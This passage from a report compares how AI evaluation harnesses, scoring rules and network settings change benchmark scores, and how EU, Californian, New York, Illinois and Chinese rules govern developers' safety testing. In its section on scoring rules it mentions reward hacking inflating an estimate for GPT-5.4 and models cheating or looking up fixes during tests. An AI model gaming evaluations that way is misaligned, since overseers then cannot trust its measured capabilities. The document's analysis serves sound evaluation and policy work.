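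Under the code, a developer deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable must leave a safety margin that allows for possible under-elicitation. This should stop it from treating a score just below its danger threshold as reassuring. The developer chooses the size of the margin and must justify it in the Model Report.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include breaking a duty under the Act and giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Article 92 also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, so the Office can check a developer's reported results against its own.

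### When outside evaluators may be left out

Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model as well. Evaluators are independent if they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and the developer does not control their conclusions. The definition does not mention testing fees, so it is unclear how much paid work would make an evaluator financially dependent. Developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside test runs without the evaluators' express permission.

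A developer can skip outside evaluation if it looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The search must have started early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and the developer must have promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The exemption is understandable because few organisations can do this work, but it also gives developers little reason to help more organisations become able to do it.

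The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The earlier model must have been on the market before the code came out or have gone through the full assessment, and there must be no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

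Whether a model qualifies for this exemption can depend heavily on the harness. Suppose an old model solves 32% of a set of hacking tasks and a new one solves 31%, in a harness that stops both after 80 steps. The new model might be far better at tasks that take 300 steps, but the benchmark would not show it. Samwald and colleagues partly guard against this by applying the code's general requirements for evaluations to these benchmarks and by asking for a wide safety margin. Even so, the developer's own test helps determine whether anyone else has to test the model before release.

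Once a model is on sale, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These duties also do not apply to a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

### High-risk systems

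Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the AI Act's requirements. High-risk systems are those for particular sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets credit, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products.

For most of the listed uses, Article 43 lets the provider do this itself. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need a notified body (an outside organisation that a national authority has approved) unless the provider has followed harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing procedure, which often already involves a notified body.

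Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand, though the Act does not fix a harness here either. This stops a provider from picking the most flattering measure after seeing the results. The code for general-purpose models has no equally plain rule. The provider still chooses the metric, but harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could narrow that choice. If a provider follows one, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

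The duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. When they apply, Article 99 will allow fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for giving authorities or notified bodies misleading information in reply to a request. For smaller companies, the cap is the lower of the two amounts.

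### California and New York regulate what developers publish

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

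The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these large developers to publish a framework describing how they set danger thresholds, assess models against them and use outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not prescribe how to run an assessment or require developers to disclose details of the harness. In its findings, the legislature calls for standardised and objective reporting, but the binding sections only encourage developers to follow best practice in what they disclose.

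The law makes a developer's own framework binding. If a company promises in its framework to make 50 attempts at every hacking task and its testers make only five, the attorney general can seek a penalty. If it promises only "appropriate elicitation", a violation would be much harder to prove, so the law gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Unlike an appliance maker seeking a waiver, a developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval, though it must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days.

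California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The law does not define when an accurate score from a weak set-up becomes misleading. A developer that knew a better harness would double the score, but published only the lower score as proof of safety, would probably struggle to argue good faith. A developer that never tried a better harness would have an easier defence, even though the law is meant to reveal danger.

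The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Amendments lowered it from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. The EU could fine the same company €15 million.

Employees may be a stronger check than the penalty. The law protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that the developer has broken it. Some of them are likely to know about a discarded harness or an unpublished result.

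New York's legislature replaced the original text of its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and much of the new text follows California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a transparency report and a ban on materially false or misleading statements, both much like California's. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

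### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes its act as the first American law to do so. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers do not need a published framework or an audit until 2028.

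The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers auditor independence in more detail than the European code does. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the findings. Auditors may see unredacted versions of what the developer published and any other material they reasonably need, although the developer can make them read it on site and restrict their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

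The auditor checks compliance with the act rather than repeating evaluations. If a developer commits to a weak test in its framework and carries it out faithfully, it could pass the audit. However, the section that the auditor has to check also bans misleading statements, so a careful auditor would need to compare the published results with the underlying records, and might well find a better score that the developer had left out. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, to make developers' claims easier to verify. The penalties match New York's, and can also apply to a developer that skips the audit.

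Two California bills from 2025 proposed other forms of outside verification, neither of which is in SB 53. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, so it extends outside auditing beyond Illinois, but only as a promise. A company that falsely claimed to have kept that promise might still break the state bans on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk.

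### China sets numbers

China's national standard for the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It developed out of TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024. The 2024 document shows what a more fixed procedure looks like:

1. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering a list of risks, such as prohibited political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer.
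2. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the main bank and has people check the answers. At least 90% must be acceptable. It repeats the check with keyword searches and with an automatic classifier, to the same pass mark.
3. It draws at least 300 questions from each of the other two sets. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

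The company may do all this itself or hire an outside assessor. These rules specify some things that American and European law do not, including the sample size and the passing score. But the company writes the questions, and easier questions raise the pass rate.

Random sampling can also let a company pass by repeating the test. A model that gives acceptable answers to 89% of a very large question bank should fail a 90% threshold, but by chance it would reach 90% on about 17% of random draws of 1,000 questions. A company that made five draws and reported only the best would pass about 60% of the time. The procedure also measures whether a service avoids forbidden or harmful answers with its safeguards on, so it would reveal little about the most the model could do for a determined attacker.

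| Jurisdiction | Who tests | What the rules prescribe | What the developer may choose | Penalty for misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer, plus outside evaluators under the code, with two exemptions | State-of-the-art evaluation; under the code, strong elicitation and a detailed report | Harness, tasks, risk scenarios and safety margin, with reasons | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
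| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Provider for most listed uses; a notified body for some | Metrics and thresholds defined before testing | The metrics, and whether to follow harmonised standards | Up to 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
| California (from January 2026) | Developer | A published framework and summaries of results | Test methods, and whether to use outsiders | Up to $1 million per violation |
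| New York (from January 2027) | Developer | Much as in California | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Developer, with a yearly compliance audit | Much as in California, plus the audit | Test methods and the auditor | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Company, with an external auditor | Voluntary commitments on controls and oversight | Whether to take part | No legal penalty |
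| China (figures from the 2024 document) | Company or a hired assessor | Minimum question banks, sample sizes and pass rates | The questions and the assessor | None in the standard itself |

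## How much can a change of harness move a score?

American and European law leave most of the harness to the developer, so it matters whether a different harness typically moves a score by one point or by thirty. Researchers have reported both. Some find that changing the harness moves scores more than changing the model does, while others find that it usually moves them little more than rerunning the same test. Much of the disagreement comes from how they designed their studies.

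Most of the evidence concerns coding tasks, because a program can check the answers. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that several of the studies use, contains 500 real bugs from open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, edits the code, and succeeds if the edited code passes the benchmark's tests.

### The case that the harness outweighs the model

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that when models of roughly equal ability attempt long tasks, their scores often vary at least as much with the harness as with the model. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the harness determines whether and how soon an error message reaches the model, and whether the model still has the information it needs to recover.

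The paper first cites public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a related coding benchmark, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard harness, a range of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own, Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. Some gaps were much larger on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% there in a harness built for coding and 34% in a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% in the coding harness and 12% in the general-purpose one.

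Different teams built these harnesses, with different amounts of effort. The paper acknowledges that such comparisons cannot show which part of a harness caused a gap, and adds a controlled experiment. Interpreting the results requires a way to divide up the variation in scores.

### Dividing the variation into parts

The paper starts from the variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the overall mean, and splits it into three parts:

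total variance = model + harness + interaction

The model part is the variance of the models' averages, and the harness part is the variance of the harnesses' averages. The interaction is what remains, because some harnesses suit some models better than others. Suppose two models run in two harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Model B | 52 | 58 | 55 |
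| Average | 56 | 54 | 55 |

The four scores are 5, 5, 3 and 3 points from the overall mean of 55, so the total variance is (25 + 25 + 9 + 9) ÷ 4 = 17. The models have the same average, so the model part of the variance is 0. The harness averages are each 1 point from the mean, so the harness part is 1. If model and harness did not interact, both models would score 56 in harness 1 and 54 in harness 2. Every score differs from that prediction by 4 points, so the interaction part is 4² = 16.

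Almost all the variation here comes from which model is paired with which harness. A leaderboard that used harness 1 would put model A ahead by 8 points, and one that used harness 2 would put model B ahead by 8. Both measurements would be correct. The developer of model A would prefer harness 1 and could defend it as an ordinary harness.

The paper accepts two designs for comparing models. A locked-harness design runs every model in one standard harness, which gives a clean ranking that may hold only in that harness. A factorial design runs at least two models in each of at least two harnesses and holds everything else constant, so it can reveal a reversal like the one in the table, but it costs at least twice as much.

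The paper's own experiment tested three models in three purpose-built harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness did not retry failed tool calls or shorten the history. The improved harness did both. The full harness also made the model check its work, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

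| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Moving from the minimal to the full harness added between 8.5 and 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by at most 5 points. The paper reports that the variance across harnesses for a fixed model averaged 18.48, which is 7.8 times the average variance across models for a fixed harness (2.37).

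Wang and colleagues prove in their study of medical tasks that the interaction between model and harness contributes to both averages. In the two-by-two example, the averages would be 17 and 16, which makes the model and harness look about equally important even though neither has much effect by itself. Separating out the interaction in the nine-cell experiment gives about 16.7 for the harness, 1.8 for the interaction and 0.6 for the model. The harness had by far the largest effect in that experiment, mostly in the same direction for every model.

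That result depends heavily on the choice of models and harnesses. The paper compares three models chosen because they were nearly tied on a public coding leaderboard, which keeps the models' effect on scores small. It also includes a harness with no recovery from failed tool calls, which makes the harnesses' effect large. The choice of models is fair because the paper's thesis covers only models of similar ability. But the ratio of 7.8 is weak evidence about other comparisons, and the paper does not claim that it is universal.

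The paper also reports six ranking reversals out of a possible nine, but the leads involved are 5 points or less, and some are half a point. The two runs in each cell never differ by more than one point, whereas two runs of 100 coding tasks would normally differ by two or three points if they varied as much as reruns in other studies. The experiment may therefore understate the role of chance.

Wang and colleagues found less dramatic effects in their own tests. They ran five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores. The harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how good their answers were on questions they all answered.

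### Comparing a harness swap with a rerun

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that most comparisons run each model only once in each harness. They cite Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, who found that scores from ten runs of the same set-up on SWE-bench Verified could differ by as much as 6 points. A 5-point gap between two harnesses, each run once, may therefore be random variation.

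They therefore used reruns as a baseline for comparison. They tested three harnesses that people use in practice, making few changes to them. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with several tools and automatic summarising of long histories. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and never summarises. Seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified in all three harnesses, and four also attempted most of the remaining tasks. They reran every model in at least one harness, and five of the seven in all three.

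At the median, rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. Most changes cancelled out, since some tasks went from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. Each of the three harnesses scored highest for two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied for the remaining model. Claude Opus 5.5 gained no clear advantage from its developer's harness, Claude Code. It solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs there, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

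On the larger set of about 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on one model. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends instructions and tool descriptions about twenty times as long at every step.

There were exceptions, and their direction depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, solving 27 in both runs while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, but that lead disappeared on the larger set. A regulator therefore could not correct for the harness's effect by adding a fixed number of points to every OpenCode score.

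A single run can make a harness effect look more certain than it is. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points in the first run and 3.4 in the second. The second gap was statistically significant, even after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap over both runs together was 1.8 points and not significant.

Liu and Han's results are limited mostly to one benchmark, although results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were similar on spreadsheet and data-analysis tasks. The faults and their fixes are public, so models may have been trained on some of them, and a model that has memorised a fix depends less on its harness. The harnesses also differed greatly in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest without solving detectably more tasks, so scores might differ more between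 harnesses under a tight token budget.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

When two harnesses are tested on the same tasks, only the tasks with different outcomes help to distinguish them. Two runs of the same 45 tasks typically differ on about six. If one harness did better on all six, the result would just meet the usual 5% standard for significance, since two equally good harnesses would produce such a one-sided split about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). A five-to-one split would fall well short of that standard.

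For larger sets, a standard approximation gives the smallest difference *d* that a comparison will detect four times out of five:

*d* ≈ 2.8 × √(*q* ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *q* is the share on which the two runs disagree. Liu and Han found that *q* was about 14% across their harness swaps. The table's figures for 45 and 445 tasks are their exact results. Those for the other two sizes come from the formula, with the 100-task figure rounded up because the formula gives slightly low values for small sets.

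| Tasks, run once in each harness | Difference detected four times in five |
|---|---|
| 45 | None, while runs disagree on only 14% of tasks |
| 100 | About 11 points |
| 445 | About 5 points |
| 2,700 | About 2 points |

A few dozen tasks can still reveal a harness that breaks the test altogether, because it will push the disagreement far above 14%, but they are too few to detect the smaller gains that companies advertise. Liu and Han mention one vendor that claimed a 2.4-point advantage over Claude Code using the same model. Confirming that gain would take around 1,900 tasks, nearly four times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

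Repeating tasks often takes less work than writing new ones. Running every task four times in each harness would roughly halve the smallest difference that the comparison could detect, if chance causes most of the disagreement between harnesses. A regulator would learn more about how the harnesses compare on those tasks, but not whether the same difference would appear on other tasks.

### When the gaps are large

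The gaps of 30 points or more plausibly appear when a harness doesn't provide something the model needs, or when someone has connected it badly to the benchmark. Mature harnesses without these problems would then give similar scores, which would explain why a swap often changes so little.

*Claw-SWE-bench* (2026), a study by Zheng, Han and colleagues that Liu and Han discuss, provides the clearest case. One harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that links a harness to a benchmark) and 73.4% with a complete one. The 54-point gap came from the adapter, so anyone who had published the lower figure as the model's score, or even the harness's, would have been badly wrong.

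*Harness-Bench* is a more ordinary example. It ran ten models in seven harnesses, once on each of 274 general office-style tasks. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B the difference was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. In the records of 261 tasks in Goose, the model called tools that did not exist 69 times, and 68 of those calls were for a tool to read files. OpenCode has such a tool, but in Goose models are meant to read text files through the command line, which other models did.

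The missing tool cannot be the whole explanation, because those requests occurred on only 33 of the 261 tasks. In other runs, Qwen reached the right decisions in Goose but never turned them into finished files. *Harness-Bench* also found a fault in a harness called Nanobot. In 38 of 237 inspected runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Nanobot replaced the results of the model's actions with a notice about shortened history before they reached the model.

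*Harness-Bench* also partly supports the claim that harnesses can matter as much as models. Among the eight models it reached through their developers' services, the gap between the highest and lowest scores within a single harness was 4.8 to 11.6 points, depending on the harness. Each model's own score varied by a similar amount across harnesses, 5.0 to 9.5 points. So when models score similarly, the choice of harness can matter about as much as the choice of model, but not 7.8 times as much.

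Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found that changing the harness reversed the ranking of two of the most capable models. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in a harness called OpenHands and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In another harness, PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. The gap between the models shifted by 38 percentage points. Each result comes from one scored run, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, but GPT's 19-task lead in PI is too large to dismiss as chance.

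PI puts no default time limit on commands, so if one hangs, the model receives no error message and the run stalls. Li and colleagues found 34 PI runs, across two benchmarks, that stalled on a final command that never finished. GPT did well in PI partly because it set its own time limits on most commands. OpenHands, by contrast, ends a run after the same action fails several times. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them the model Kimi K3 had repeated an edit request with a required part missing. A habit can therefore lower a model's score in one harness when another harness would allow or correct it.

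Liu and Han's largest loss had a similar cause. OpenCode limits the length of a single response and does nothing when the limit cuts one off. With Qwen3.8-27B, 34 of its runs on the larger task set ended with a cut-off response, and 33 of those failed. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 runs with the same model, but it nearly always prompted the model to continue, and only one run ended at the cutoff. Raising OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks increased its successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which suggests that the limit was part of the cause, though the gain fell just short of statistical significance.

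Training may also make a model dependent on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while the original models' scores varied far less. A developer that trains its model in its own harness could therefore have good reason to say that an outside harness understates the model's ability. But models don't reliably score highest in their developer's harness. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude did best in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, while GPT never got its highest score in OpenAI's Codex.

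Studies of established harnesses mostly find smaller gaps. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on 36 long research and engineering tasks, scored from 0 to 1. Each model ran three times in Claude Code, OpenCode and its own developer's harness. The order of the models never changed. When only the best of three attempts counted, each model's scores differed by no more than 0.035 between harnesses. Average scores varied a little more, with Kimi scoring up to 0.055 higher in other harnesses than in Claude Code. The harnesses seem to have affected the models' consistency more than their best performance.

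Even a mature harness can evidently suit a particular model badly. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models in four harnesses on 67 multilingual office tasks. GLM-5.1 varied by only 0.9 points across the harnesses, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3 in Claude Code and 69.8 in Codex, both mature products. The older Claude Opus 4.7 also did worst in Codex, which might mean that Claude models and Codex work poorly together, but GPT-5.5 had no similar drop in Claude Code. Each figure is the best of three runs, which raises all of them but is unlikely to produce a gap of 22.5 points.

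The size of a reported gain therefore helps a regulator judge what caused it. A developer that reports a 30-point gain from its harness has probably fixed a specific problem, such as a missing tool or a response limit, and should be able to name the problem and show it in the transcripts. A 3-point gain from one run of 100 tasks may be due to chance alone.

### Prompt wording

Prompts are among the easiest parts of a harness to change, and developers can tune them almost without limit. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Claude Opus 4.8 automatically optimised the harness for another model, LongCat-2.0. It read records of LongCat-2.0's work on three tasks and revised the harness over four rounds, changing only the opening instructions, a few standing rules and some automatic reminders. The revisions included, for example, an instruction to restore the best version of its work before finishing.

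The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used for tuning and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 on such tasks when it used the revised harness. There was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task. Three tasks are too few to measure the 0.12 gain precisely, but overfitting would produce a smaller gain on new tasks, as seen here. This is why NAAIMES recommend keeping a separate set of questions for the final score.

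The experiment changed reminders as well as wording, so it does not isolate the effect of the wording. Liu and Han came closer to doing so when they gave OpenCode the exact message that Claude Code uses to make a model continue. They reran 41 tasks that had failed at or near the response limit, twice with the message and twice without. The pass rate was 63.4% with it and 58.5% without, a difference that chance could easily produce. Many responses that had hit the limit did not hit it on the rerun, so some tasks passed even without the message.

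The wording of a task can also change the result. Liu and Han cite *A Jagged Frontier* (2026), by Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, who reworded coding tasks without changing their meaning. The model most robust to the rewording differed between two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. A developer that shows its model is robust to rewording in one harness therefore hasn't shown that it would be robust in another.

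### Network access and scoring rules

A setting outside the harness can matter more than the harness. In Liu and Han's early runs, the models could use the internet, and the official fix for every fault was available on the code-hosting site GitHub. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 312 of 439 runs (71%), while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network.

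The runs that looked up the fix may have involved different tasks, so the 25-point gap does not isolate the effect of looking it up. But an online test would probably have inflated DeepSeek's and Qwen's scores relative to Claude's in every harness. Liu and Han discarded the results. They had first stated the offline condition in the prompt, and then blocked access at the network. A developer's report that its models "had no internet access" could describe either method, but only a network block reliably prevents a model from looking up the answer.

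Scoring rules can change a result after the runs have finished. *PolyWorkBench* scored the same runs in two ways. One score was the average over all tasks in the best single run, and the other used the best of three attempts at each task. GPT-5.5 was tested in four harnesses. In one of them, OpenClaw, it got its lowest score under the first rule (79.4) and its highest under the second (91.7).

Partial credit has a similar effect. When *Harness-Bench* tested GPT-5.6 Luna in seven harnesses, Claude Code had the highest average score, but OpenClaw completed 26.3% of tasks in full, compared with 24.1% for Claude Code. The share of tasks completed in full is usually more relevant to a company that needs finished reports, or to an official asking whether a model can carry out a whole attack.

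It is harder to decide how to score attempts in which the model cheats. METR faced this problem when reward hacking inflated its first estimate for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, METR gave three time horizons, depending on how it counted cheating. One figure may not be enough. Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 attempts at a task, solves it honestly in 50, cheats in 20 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out (50 ÷ 80).

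Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting the 20 attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved any of those tasks honestly. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on the other 80, although a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. The evaluator could instead close the loophole and run those tasks again to measure how the model does without it.

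## When does a developer's change make a test more valid?

A developer that raises a score by changing the harness may have fixed a faulty test or made the test easier. In July 2026, OpenAI reran the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two settings changed, and its model's score nearly tripled. The case is well documented because OpenAI and the benchmark's owner, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, both explained their reasons, and the foundation later tested another OpenAI model with both the original and the changed settings.

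ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. ARC Prize's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a scoring rule that rewards learning quickly. If a good human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores (*h* ÷ *a*)² for that level, up to a cap, and later levels count for more. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. A model that doesn't retain what it has learned can therefore score badly even if it wins, because it uses extra actions to learn the same things again.

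Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize takes its official scores for commercial models from 55 others, the semi-private set.

### What the official harness removed

In July, the official harness repeated these steps:

1. It sent the model the current grid and a text record of earlier grids, actions and replies.
2. The model reasoned privately, then wrote a visible reply that ended with its next action.
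3. The harness carried out the action and added the visible reply to the record, but discarded the private reasoning.
4. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

The model could preserve its thinking only by writing notes in its visible reply. The harness could also keep at most about 42 grids, because each grid has 4,096 cells and each cell takes at least one character. Good human players need about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game, so a model that played equally well would lose the record of the level's start before finishing it.

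OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's staff read some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to find out why it had scored 7.8% on the semi-private set. They then switched on two settings in the company's API, the interface through which other software uses its models. One setting, retained reasoning, gives the model its earlier private reasoning at every step. The other, compaction, summarises the history when it grows too long, so the harness no longer has to drop the oldest part.

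OpenAI reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% with the two settings on. With the settings on, Sol also wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The company says the model spent less time thinking before each action because it no longer had to work out the game again each time.

The 38.3% is not comparable with official scores on the semi-private set. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless reported that it beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, an official score from different games and a different harness. There is no obvious way to convert one score into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes them as harder. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the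 paper's description better, but one model is weak evidence.

### Which setting mattered

OpenAI reported only the combined effect of its two settings. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to separate their effects using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. He compared ARC Prize's two current harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter, with two intermediate versions. Standard works like the July harness, and Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own memory features.

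| Harness | Old history | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning returned | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summaries and notes | Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summaries only | Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter | Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Replacing dropped history with summaries, while still inviting notes, raised the score in all four games and closed 86% of the gap between Standard and Provider Adapter. Also returning the private reasoning might have helped more, but Provider Adapter clearly beat the version with summaries and notes in only one game.

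These figures are rough. Lencevicius counted one run per harness and game, but two Standard runs of the same game scored 58.2 and 18.1. He replaced another run after changing a setting, and counting the original would raise the "summaries only" average from 36.3 to 49.7. He also chose games with a large published gap between the two harnesses, so the average gain is probably larger than it would be on other games.

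A separate experiment shows more clearly when lost history matters. Lencevicius gave GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, artificial tasks in which it saw a fact early and needed it much later. The model always succeeded when it had the full history, and also when the harness had dropped the fact but the model could look it up again. When it could not look the fact up, it succeeded in 15 of 200 tasks (7.5%), slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. A player in ARC-AGI-3 is somewhere between the last two cases, because it can often rediscover a forgotten rule by experimenting, but doing so uses up actions and lowers its score.

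ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 25 public games fit this account. In Standard, the model cleared 83% of the first and second levels it reached but 58% of those from the fourth onwards. In Provider Adapter, it cleared 94% and 84%. It finished nine games in Provider Adapter and none in Standard.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that people had built for the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He allowed general API settings if the company had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and they were available to all API users. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this was acceptable if the settings and cost were clearly reported.

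In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, in both harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private set at six levels of reasoning effort. The table rounds costs to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score in Standard | Score in Provider Adapter | Cost in Standard | Cost in Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
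| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

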